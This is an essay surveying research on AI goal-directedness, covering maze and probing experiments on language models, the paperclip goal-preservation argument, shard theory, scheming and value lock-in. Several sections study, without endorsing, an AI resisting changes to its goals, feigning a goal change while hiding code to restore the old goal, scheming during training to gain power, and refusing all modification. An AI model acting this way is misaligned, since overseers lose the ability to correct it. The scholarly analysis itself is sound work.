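MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores 0 for anything it cannot affect, which seems to deal with the missing cheese and the stone. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that if 0 is the highest score available, every behaviour is as goal-directed as possible. That reply is weak because MacDermott and colleagues present their score as a measure of the evidence for a goal, and an empty maze gives no evidence about whether a mouse likes cheese. The black hole is a harder case because the score depends on how we describe the outcome. The mouse scores 0 if the utility function counts only where it ends up, but a mouse that takes the shortest route can score above 0 if the function also counts how soon it gets there.

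Their objection about how finely we specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or only to stop feeling hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. In general, we have to distinguish a goal with n conditions from one that adds another condition to those n. For example, one tennis player may want to win, while another wants to win in under an hour. Experiments can settle some of these questions. We could offer the mouse cream cheese, or feed it first, just as we could hold a match to the thermostat's metal strip. But there is always another condition to test, and we can't determine from a score for "getting the cheese" which of the finer goals the mouse has.

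Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If only the first to arrive gets to eat, a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or may just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, we need to know what it expects the other mouse to do, and that depends on what the other mouse expects of it. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Treating the second mouse as part of the maze would give a score that holds only until that mouse changes its habits. This is probably their most important objection for AGI, which would constantly deal with people and other AI systems that adapt to it.

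Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. This is right, but a relative measure can still be informative. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we have chosen the platform, the speed has a correct value, and we can use it to predict when the train will arrive. Similarly, once we have chosen the outcomes and the candidate goals, there is a correct answer to how well the cheese predicts the mouse's moves. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such scores as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. A high score for cheese still does not prove that the mouse wants cheese, because an untested goal might predict its moves just as well.

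### What behaviour cannot settle

Even if we know a system's goal exactly and have watched how it behaves, we may not be able to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much we can predict. They assume that an AI knows the effects of its actions in the setting where we have watched it, and that it always takes the action it expects to be best.

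In the main example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B and tries to make as many patients healthy as possible. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Two of the types have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for two types and B for three. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. According to one model of the disease that fits all the existing records, A would then work for one type and B for four. According to another model that fits the records equally well, A would work for four types and B for two. The AI may have learned either model. We could not have noticed the difference before, but with the new patients the first model leads the AI to prescribe B and the second A.

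Bellot and colleagues can calculate from the records alone that the AI could expect B's success rate to be anywhere from 40 percentage points below A's to 80 points above. If the whole range were above zero, we could be sure that the AI would choose B. Their first theorem states exactly when we can rule out a choice this way. Roughly, the records help more if the new condition was already common in the old setting. Watching the AI in several settings also helps. But if the AI learns that its environment has changed and we have no idea how, no amount of past behaviour lets us rule out any choice.

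If we are also unsure of the goal, the range widens. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue its own idea of health, which agrees with ours for at least 90% of the patients we would call healthy. The range then runs from 64 points below to 82 above. If we know nothing about how its goal relates to ours, the range covers every possibility.

These results describe the worst case, since they allow any model of the disease that fits the records, however contrived. A doctor could probably rule out some of these models, and Bellot and colleagues show that even modest knowledge of causes narrows the range. The problem is still serious for lock-in, because an AI that came to hold power would be in a situation unlike any in which people had observed it. A long record of good behaviour might be compatible with very different behaviour there.

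### Unwilling or unable

A system may fail to reach a goal because it is incapable, or because it isn't really trying. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might have a bad nose or might not care much for cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses. Their measure is

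goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, even if it did badly. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance. A system that reliably did the opposite of what it was told would score below 0, whereas the mouse that avoids cheese does not.

The researchers needed to know what each model could do if it tried, so they split larger tasks into parts. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. It could repeat the measurements without limit. The researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. If random towers averaged 15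 cm, the simulated builder's averaged 18 cm and the model's averaged 17 cm, the model would score 2/3.

Every model they tested took fewer measurements per block when it had to build a tower than when it only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well short of what it could do. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests the researchers were measuring a fairly general trait. They ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

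A low score does not show that a model lacks goals, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard it pursued the goal in its instructions. Training may also have taught a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing those goals effectively. The method also assumes that models try harder at small tasks than at large ones. If a model makes equally little effort at both, we will underestimate its ability and overestimate its effort.

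### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language model on a task similar to the mouse's. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They gave it a text map of a square grid, with symbols for the walls, its own position and the goal, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open floors to dense mazes.

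On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves lay on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but in the densest mazes only 67% of its moves were optimal. Choosing at random among the four directions would usually be right between a quarter and half of the time, so assuming that the model is trying to reach the goal predicts its moves well. Its errors also look more like limited ability than lack of interest, since it did worse as the mazes became harder. The researchers had hoped to test it on partly hidden grids as well, but both it and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking walked into known dead ends so often that the researchers could not tell inability from not trying.

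The model may instead have learned habits, such as moving up and to the right, that happened to suit many of the grids. To test this, the researchers rotated, reflected or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes keep a maze equally hard but would disrupt a habit tied to particular directions. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no statistically significant difference in performance. This cannot prove that there was no difference, but the measured effects were small, and a strong directional habit would probably have shown up.

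They then added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few non-optimal moves in these mazes, but 75% of them went towards the key. In a third set of mazes, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67% of runs.

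The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys are worth having in games. A simpler possibility is that it was following its instructions where they did not apply, since the instructions for these mazes explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open a door. Either way, the useless key is a small, real example of the problem with finely specified goals. In mazes without keys, "reach the goal" and "reach the goal, and pick up a key if it's on the way" predict exactly the same moves, so nobody could have distinguished the two goals until the researchers put a key in the maze.

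### Looking for the goal inside

Because behaviour alone leaves much undetermined, Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the numbers the network computed whether each square on the grid contained a wall, open floor, the model or the goal.

Before the model began its written reasoning, the probes identified about 75% of squares correctly. They nearly always labelled the true goal square as the goal, but they often gave its neighbours the same label. Even on the largest grids, their best estimate of the position of the model or the goal was on average less than two steps off. They were much less accurate on walls. Overall accuracy fell to 60% after the model had reasoned.

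Other probes correctly predicted the model's next move 42% of the time before it reasoned and 66% afterwards. They were better at predicting the next five moves before the reasoning, when they got 7% of sequences fully correct. Random guessing would get about one in a thousand, but this is a weak baseline because a route through a grid often repeats the same move. Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning shifts the model from a rough map and a longer plan towards choosing the next step.

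They also used the recovered maps to study the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the goal and the walls had been where the probes placed them. So the model may often have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map of the maze. But at every grid size, its moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the recovered one. The researchers attribute this to the blurred positions. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, but partly because more moves then count as correct.

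It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes found. The researchers took internal activity from a run in which the goal or the model was somewhere else and copied it into the current run. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, whether they did so where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. The information that guides its moves therefore seems to be spread across many layers.

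A more basic difficulty is that the probes found something like a belief about where the goal is, not whatever makes the model go there. They recovered a map with the goal's position marked, but the prompt had already given that position, and a model with no tendency to go there might still have encoded it.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone will find such a thing by probing. They criticise Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B, giving some a training signal on every word of a text and others on only one or ten. They reasoned that systems which do well on sparse rewards have to look further ahead, and so are more goal-directed. They trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their internal activity, and it still worked on copies trained on a different set of maths problems. But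 the classifier detected how a model had been trained, which doesn't by itself show that the model is goal-directed.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can pursue the same goal through completely different internal arrangements, and that a single system may have several such arrangements, so a probe trained to recognise one may miss the others. They also object that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might search only for yellow things in a world where the yellow things are cheese. We could reasonably say that it is looking for cheese, although nothing inside it represents cheese as such.

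They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that networks trained separately on the same task need not share a recognisable pattern in their weights. It provides little evidence about whether we could find a goal in a single network by studying it closely. It also used weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used activity.

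In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Distance was one factor, and the network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was nearby. So the network had at least two goals, and its circumstances affected which one it followed.

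About halfway through the network, researchers found eleven channels, each a grid of numbers, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they raised a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage, the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This shows that the network used the information in these channels. Nobody has shown that GPT-OSS-20B uses such information at any single layer.

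The edits gave only partial control over where the network went. It sometimes failed to go to the edited position, as it sometimes failed to go to real cheese, and it was hard to steer far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese. One could also describe the edit as changing the network's representation of where the cheese was, but not its tendency to move towards cheese. Even in this small network, the goal was not stored in a single component that an engineer could replace.

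## An imagined AI with one permanent goal: whether goals would stay fixed and be defended

The best-known argument about how advanced AI would treat its goals concerns an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which is much simpler than the goals of the maze-solving network. According to the argument, this machine would keep its goal permanently and resist anyone who tried to change it.

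### The goal preservation argument

Suppose engineers offer to make the machine want thumbtacks instead. It predicts that it will make 100 more paperclips if it keeps its present goal. If it accepts the new one, it will finish the 10 paperclips already on the bench and then make only thumbtacks. The machine still wants only paperclips when it decides, so it compares the two futures by the number of paperclips in them and refuses, however many thumbtacks it would make. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses the same two products to set out the argument. In a popular version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to be killed.

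In symbols, an agent with utility function U refuses a change of goal if

E[U | it keeps U] > E[U | it accepts the change],

where E is the expected value. The gap between the two sides tells us how much the machine would give up to protect its goal. If the engineers had an even chance of changing it by force, it would expect to lose 45 paperclips on average, so it would sacrifice up to 45 to be sure of stopping them. It does not need to fear change or be fond of itself. Protecting the goal is an instrumental goal, like keeping the queen in chess.

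Omohundro included goal preservation among the tendencies he described in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated these as instrumental values that would help with a wide range of final goals. According to *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, some critics disliked the word "drive" because it suggests human motivation, but Omohundro meant only a disposition. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and found that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires, so the disposition doesn't depend on an odd goal like making paperclips.

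The argument assumes that the AI has a goal, can tell what the goal is, and judges its own future by that goal.

Some goals give an AI no reason to resist a change of goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020) points out that in AI planning, a branch of the field that represents goals as symbols, a goal is usually a state to bring about, so a machine's goal might be to make enough paperclips rather than as many as possible. If ten are enough, the machine achieves its goal whether or not it later switches to making thumbtacks.

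An AI that can't tell what its goal is can't check whether a proposed change would preserve it. Outsiders can also be mistaken about the goal. Miller and colleagues consider an AI that keeps a count of its progress in memory and finds it easier to write a huge number there than to do the work. The AI seems to have abandoned its goal, but they answer that its goal was always to have a high number in memory and that we had misidentified it. That may be right in this case, but it is a risky way to defend the argument. If we can redescribe every change of goal as the discovery of the real goal, then the claim that agents keep their goals is compatible with any behavior and can't help us predict what an agent will do.

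The third assumption, and the easiest to overlook, is that the machine judges every future day by today's goal. That is, it tries to maximise the sum of V₀(sₜ) over all future days, where V₀ is its goal today and sₜ is the state of the world on day t. A different machine might judge each day by the goal it will have then, maximising the sum of Vₜ(sₜ), where Vₜ is its goal on day t. This machine would not object to becoming a thumbtack maker, since it would expect to make plenty of thumbtacks. It would prefer even more to acquire a goal that is trivially easy to achieve, such as wanting the sky to be above the ground.

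### Why would anyone end up with such a machine?

In 2022 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist accepted the argument but asked why people expect AGI to be the kind of machine it describes. In such a machine, an outermost loop with a fixed goal, which nostalgebraist called a wrapper, directs everything else the machine can do. The machine would try to keep its wrapper, but that doesn't explain how it got one.

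Humans are generally intelligent, and they don't seem to have wrappers. They work out how to achieve things without one fixed goal directing everything they do, and they often welcome changes in what they want. A child who loves spaceships at eight may study engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. With a wrapper, the thirty-year-old would still be using everything they had learned to pursue an eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. Money pumps don't resolve nostalgebraist's question either, since an agent whose values change this slowly would lose little to them.

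Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that goals probably start out unstable and become stable, because a system that keeps pushing in one direction gets more done. He compared an agent with changing goals to a woman called Alice who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Once human Alice is capable enough, she will try to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two may agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, which both prefer to undoing each other's work every month. Alice doesn't need a stable goal to begin with, because both versions of her prefer stability, though each would rather the stable goal be her own.

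Bensinger's reply works well for an agent that swings between known extremes, like Alice, who can look up the next full moon. It works less well for the child who loved spaceships. At eight, the child could not have known what to guard against, and at thirty may not want to undo the change. The reply therefore gives a reason to expect AGI to remove violent internal conflicts, but a weaker reason to expect it to prevent slow drift.

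Other people who answered nostalgebraist thought that much of the worry about AI does not require a fixed goal, because a mind that kept changing what it pursued would still find money and power useful for most of its pursuits. If so, such an AI could be dangerous, but its rule would not necessarily fix any values. An AGI with changeable, humanlike values might still cause values to become fixed by choosing to build a machine with a fixed goal, because that machine would use the universe's resources more efficiently.

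### Shard theory

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, thinks that a learning system has a spread of possible values rather than one goal that it pursues in every situation. In his view, the situation affects which values are active, and the spread changes as the system meets new situations. He and Alex Turner developed this view as shard theory.

When an action earns a reward, training strengthens the computation that led to it in that situation. After many rewards, the system has many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each of which tends to become active in situations like those that produced it. Shard theory is meant to apply to people as well. A parent may sincerely say that they would love their child whatever happened. But if a machine could replace the child's mind with Napoleon's, the parent might find that they did not love the resulting person. According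 to the theory, the parent's values need not have changed, because their love was always a response to certain features of the child, and they had never had to imagine those features disappearing. The maze-solving network also fits the theory fairly well, since it was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close.

Shards complicate the goal preservation argument. Each shard would lose influence if something replaced it, but the existing shards may benefit from adding a new one. Pope imagines someone with ordinary values, such as not stealing and being nice, who has to choose between charities. Their values give little guidance, so they try utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being. It helps them choose, but some of its implications about stealing and being nice conflict with their older values. They can then modify utilitarianism, restrict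 it to certain questions or give it up. Pope thinks people who adopt a milder version, in which one follows the rules that would do the most good, may have gone through something like this. He expects many learning systems to go through a similar process, so something like moral philosophy would be normal for AI.

If Pope is right, an agent can change its values without acting against them, and there is no general answer to whether it would accept a new goal. But Pope also expects sufficiently intelligent shards to bargain with one another until the whole system acts as though it had a utility function. This resembles Alice's compromise with the werewolf, except that Pope's compromise includes many values and may have to be renegotiated when the system faces unfamiliar situations.

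Pope draws a hopeful conclusion about alignment, the attempt to give AI the values its makers intend. If an AI had a single goal, any error in that goal might leave the AI caring about nothing that we care about. But if humans and AI both have a range of values, the two can partly overlap. A future controlled by AI values might then be worse than we would like but still have some value.

### Clean and messy goals

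In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal sits in what he calls a goal slot, and the rest of the system uses its knowledge and reasoning to pursue whatever is in the slot. Replacing "paperclips" with "thumbtacks" would immediately produce an equally competent thumbtack maker. In a messy system, goals emerge from a tangle of impulses, desires and rules of thumb, and it is hard to say which parts are terminal goals, instrumental goals, beliefs or skills. Carlsmith finds the distinction somewhat unclear and treats it as a matter of degree.

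Carlsmith places humans somewhere between planning explicitly and acting on habit. We can plan how to do an unfamiliar task, so we have something like an engine that can serve many goals. But we also reach for a biscuit because we happened to walk past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons out every trade, even though the same instincts would fail with cryptocurrency. Carlsmith expects the pressures on AI to be similarly mixed, because varied tasks favour explicit planning, while the need to work quickly on familiar tasks favours habits. He therefore thinks AI at or somewhat above roughly human level will probably remain messy to some extent.

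In a messy system, changing the goal may also change how well the system works. Carlsmith compares two equally strong and intelligent applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will flinch when he has to push animals into cages. Bob's compassion affects what he notices and can bring himself to do, as well as what he wants.

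Messy systems can defend their goals, as people do, but they have no easy way to check whether they have succeeded. The paperclip maker can compare the contents of its goal slot before and after an upgrade. Bob can't easily tell whether a training course that made him calmer around cages also made him care less about animals. A clean goal would be easier for an AI to preserve, but also easier for anyone with access to the slot to replace.

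### The quarrel over goal realism

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against the idea of a goal slot. They mainly dispute the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Some people conclude this because a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while an AI that values good behavior for its own sake needs a fairly specific one, so there are more possible schemers.

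Belrose and Pope reply that a parallel argument would wrongly predict that neural networks can't learn addition from a few examples. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong, but the network still learned to add numbers it hadn't seen, so training does not pick at random from the functions that fit the data. Critics answered that we should give simpler possibilities more weight, which would explain why the network learned to add but wouldn't guarantee that a network learns the goal its makers want.

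Someone might still defend the counting argument by treating all goals, rather than all behaviours, as equally likely, on the grounds that goals are the underlying cause of behaviour. Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are fundamental in this way. They defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many habits that depend on the situation, some of which people may then describe as pursuing a goal. Belrose later explained that they needed this part of the essay only to answer people who still thought counting could work.

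One argument is that goal slots are inefficient. A system that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current one, and could not take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training usually gets better results by fitting the whole network to the task.

They also argue that a system may not pursue the goal written inside it. They imagine a hospital where a language model suggests many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one that seems least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given enough suggestions, the second program might pick a plan to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't pick a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because it learned from records of ordinary operations and has no reason to give blackmail an especially good score. So we can't infer a system's behaviour from its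 scoring rule. But the second program only filters plans, and training on long tasks might produce systems that make their own.

Carlsmith replied that some explanations do depend on a goal that someone has in mind. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, and he has a representation of going there and of how the ticket would help. An AI that planned in this way would have a goal in a fairly strong sense, whatever the goal was made of. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a weak sense. Belrose said that she and Pope had not meant to deny that goals describe some AI systems well, and by then the two sides were much closer than the word "realism" suggests.

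A commenter defended describing agents by their goals with a chess example similar to Dennett's. Suppose nobody has ever seen a chess program turn a pawn into a knight, which is legal but rarely a good idea. A list of the program's past moves gives us no reason to expect that move, but if we assume the program is trying to win, we can predict the move whenever it is the best one.

### What does the frog want?

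Belrose and Pope discuss an example from Fodor. A frog snaps at flies and at other small black dots, but nearly all the small black dots in its pond are flies. Evolution could not have selected for frogs that want flies over frogs that want black dots, because both would catch the same number of flies. Fodor believed there must be a fact about which of the two the frog is aiming at, and he took the puzzle as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think the frog has no goal that precise. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for AI.

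The chess commenter thought the uncertainty would make no difference to the danger. If a superintelligent frog surrounded the sun with machinery to make more flies, and the flies were also black dots, we would be in the same trouble whether it wanted flies or black dots. Being unsure which it wanted would not stop the frog from acting.

That is right about the danger but not about everything the frog would do. In a pond, describing the frog's goal as flies or as black dots predicts the same snaps. A frog that can build things may find that black dots are much easier to make without wings, and it will then fill the solar system with either flies or specks of soot. Perhaps nothing in the frog today determines which, but it will eventually do one or the other. Predictions limited to "the situations they are likely to meet" are therefore as weak a reassurance about lock-in as a long record of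 good behaviour. Belrose and Pope accept that nobody yet knows which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

Engineers can sometimes settle such questions in advance. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to play a video game where it had to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to go right, and ignored the coin when they put it elsewhere. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this. This is encouraging, because the AI could have learned something much stranger that happened to fit the extra games. But the engineers had to know that they needed to separate "coin" from "right".

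### Changing a goal to get more of it

Even the paperclip maker might agree to change its goal. Suppose it would make 100 paperclips if left running, but the engineers are frightened of it and there is a 50% chance that they will switch it off before it makes any. If it keeps its goal, it can expect to make 50. Suppose also that the engineers would leave it running if it adopted a mixed goal that gave equal weight to paperclips and their wishes, and that it would then make 60. Judged by its present goal, changing would be the better choice.

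Miller and colleagues say that an agent should change its utility function only if the change is better according to its current one. They expect this to happen mainly when the agent cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly see its goals. An AI might make itself hate breaking promises so that others would trust it, or hate giving in to blackmail so that nobody would try to blackmail it. An AI that wants more paperclips to exist might even make itself detest green ones, so that its enemies would make green paperclips to hurt it.

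The machine would do even better by only pretending to change its goal, so others would look for evidence that is hard to fake. It might also actually change its goal after hiding a program that would later restore the old one. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that has changed to search itself for such programs, since it would no longer want the old goal back.

A series of sensible changes to an AI's goal can end very badly, judged by the original goal. In one example, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Peace would allow so many more thumbtacks that the allies accept. The original paperclip maker now wants to get rid of paperclips, even though it agreed to every step. It could have protected itself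 by adding a clause to the first change that forbade any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But a thumbtack maker might not trust an ally with such a clause.

These examples are consistent with the goal preservation argument, because the machine still judges each change by its present goal and sometimes accepts it. They also suggest when goals would be flexible. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal, since it has nobody to bargain with. If they are right, the goal it had after earlier bargaining might become permanent once it had that much power.

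If many evenly matched AIs were competing and each could barely survive, each would have to give more and more weight to whatever made it a better ally or a more frightening enemy. Miller and colleagues think such AIs might converge on almost the same utility function, with very little left of their original goals. They stress that this is only a possibility, and it could happen only if the AIs failed to agree on limits.

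An AI might also learn that its goal makes no sense. For example, an AI that wanted to send as many souls as possible to heaven might conclude that heaven did not exist. It would then have to replace or reinterpret its goal, and it could not decide how by choosing whatever is best by its present goal.

### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to its goals. If the agent gives up a goal on Monday and does nothing to pursue it on Tuesday, it isn't neglecting any goal it still has. They conclude that the agent is at no point irrational for giving up the goal.

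A critic replied with a slightly simplified version of one of their own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. The critic agrees that she does nothing irrational on the second day. But when she decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue, and pressing the button is necessary for that, so her decision looks like an ordinary failure of instrumental rationality.

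Southan answered that Marian can use her present goal to think about the future and still regard the unpainted wall as irrelevant, because by then she will no longer have the goal of a blue wall. Whether this is right seems to depend on what she wanted. If she wanted the wall to be blue, it will still be unpainted after she changes her mind. But if she only wanted not to fail at her goals, she can avoid failure by having none. The paperclip maker is by definition like Marian in the first case. It wants paperclips to exist, so it will consider 10 paperclips worse than 100, whatever it expects to want later.

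Southan's target is the claim that rationality alone would lead an AI to preserve its goals, which is narrower than the paper's critics assumed. Southan does not predict that AIs will abandon their goals, and accepts that there may be other reasons to expect goals to last. One commenter suggested that AIs will probably care about outcomes in the lasting way that people do, because we have no good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan found this plausible, but noted that it depends on facts about the AI we are likely to build, while Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about almost any superintelligence. The timing problem is a good objection to the argument from rationality alone, but it gives much less reason to expect a particular machine to abandon its goals.

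### In defence of many values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) thinks that a single fixed goal would make an AI less intelligent. He begins with animals. An animal spits out a berry because it tastes bitter, without calculating its chances of survival. Its sense of taste substitutes for natural selection, since the animal avoids the berry before the berry can kill it. Evolution added more and more of these internal criteria, including pain, fear, curiosity and social norms, without ever combining them into one utility function. They often conflict. A hungry person eats freely, then remembers their diet once they are less hungry. Heylighen considers this conflict useful because each value keeps the others from going to extremes, and a value that was just overridden can take over when circumstances change, such as when a noise in the dark signals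 possible danger.

He argues that language models absorb many human values along with human knowledge, and that these values help them identify what is relevant. A machine that judged everything by one goal would have far too much to consider. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can unfold in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, and the real world is far less orderly than chess. He concludes that a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips could never work out how to remove every obstacle.

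The calculation is correct, but it is an objection only to a machine that examines every possibility. Chess programs pursue the single goal of winning and play far better than any human, because they have good ways of choosing which moves to examine. A paperclip maker could also use rules of thumb without valuing them for their own sake, and it would not need to remove every obstacle to do a great deal of damage. Heylighen's case is stronger as an account of what training on human text is likely to produce. It applies less clearly to systems that developers also train on the results of long tasks, since that training may reward single-mindedness.

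A system can have many values that never change. In a frozen copy of a system, a mixture of values would be as permanent as a single goal of making paperclips, though the system's behaviour would be more moderate and harder to predict.

### Could an AI lock in its own values?

Some forecasters expect AIs to become intelligent enough, perhaps within a few years, to lock in their own values, or to solve alignment well enough to lock in any values someone chooses. On this view, the values AIs have at that point matter most.

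The claim assumes that an AI will want to keep its values, which follows from the goal preservation argument only if the AI judges the future by its present values. Experiments can test whether today's models resist changes to their values and whether they keep to a goal that someone has given them. The claim also assumes that the AI can pass its values on to more capable successors. A clean system could copy its goal slot, but a messy one would have to find out what its values were and then check that a different mind had them, which is much the same problem that human engineers face now.

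The AI's values would stay fixed only if nobody else could change them either. Sceptics point out that many companies are building many kinds of AI and keep training their models on new data, which may alter the models' goals each time. An AI would have to stop this training or learn to control its effects. It would have to do so while competing with AIs that had made no such effort, unless it had already won that competition or an institution protected its values.

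A messy AI that could not identify its values might still preserve them by refusing to let anyone change any part of it. But it would then have to give up most learning, and rivals that kept learning would probably overtake it.

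## Language models asked what they prefer

To know whether a language model would defend its values, we first need to know whether it has any. Researchers have tried to find out by giving models thousands of choices between two outcomes and checking whether one set of preferences explains the answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) reported that larger models' answers look more like those of an agent with a utility function. Studies from 2026 also found some pattern in the answers, but reached different conclusions about how coherent it is and whether it affects the models' other behavior.

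### From answers to a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, some about the world, such as "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and others about the model itself, such as "You receive a kayak". They asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes keep choosing the same letter regardless of which outcome it stands for. If a model always answers "A", swapping the order splits its choices evenly between the two outcomes, which the researchers count as indifference.

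There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only some, mainly pairing outcomes that seemed close in value and that they had rarely asked about before.

A model may answer the same question differently on different tries. The researchers therefore gave each outcome a spread of utilities instead of a single number. The utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the model picks x over y with probability

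P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of ½, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer then searches for the averages and variances that best match the recorded answers.

Shah objected that any behaviour fits some utility function. The researchers avoided this problem by testing each fitted function on choices they had not used to fit it. A function that predicts those choices has captured a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

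The tests covered 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The functions predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately for larger models. Larger models also answered more decisively and were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

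These results concern completeness and transitivity, which are enough for a ranking but not for expected-utility maximisation, so the researchers also asked about gambles. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes. This held even when a model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates.

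Larger models also tended to value a situation according to its chance of leading to a good result, as an agent with instrumental goals would. The pattern disappeared when the chances were unrealistic, with hard work making a promotion less likely. In another test, models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models chose the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

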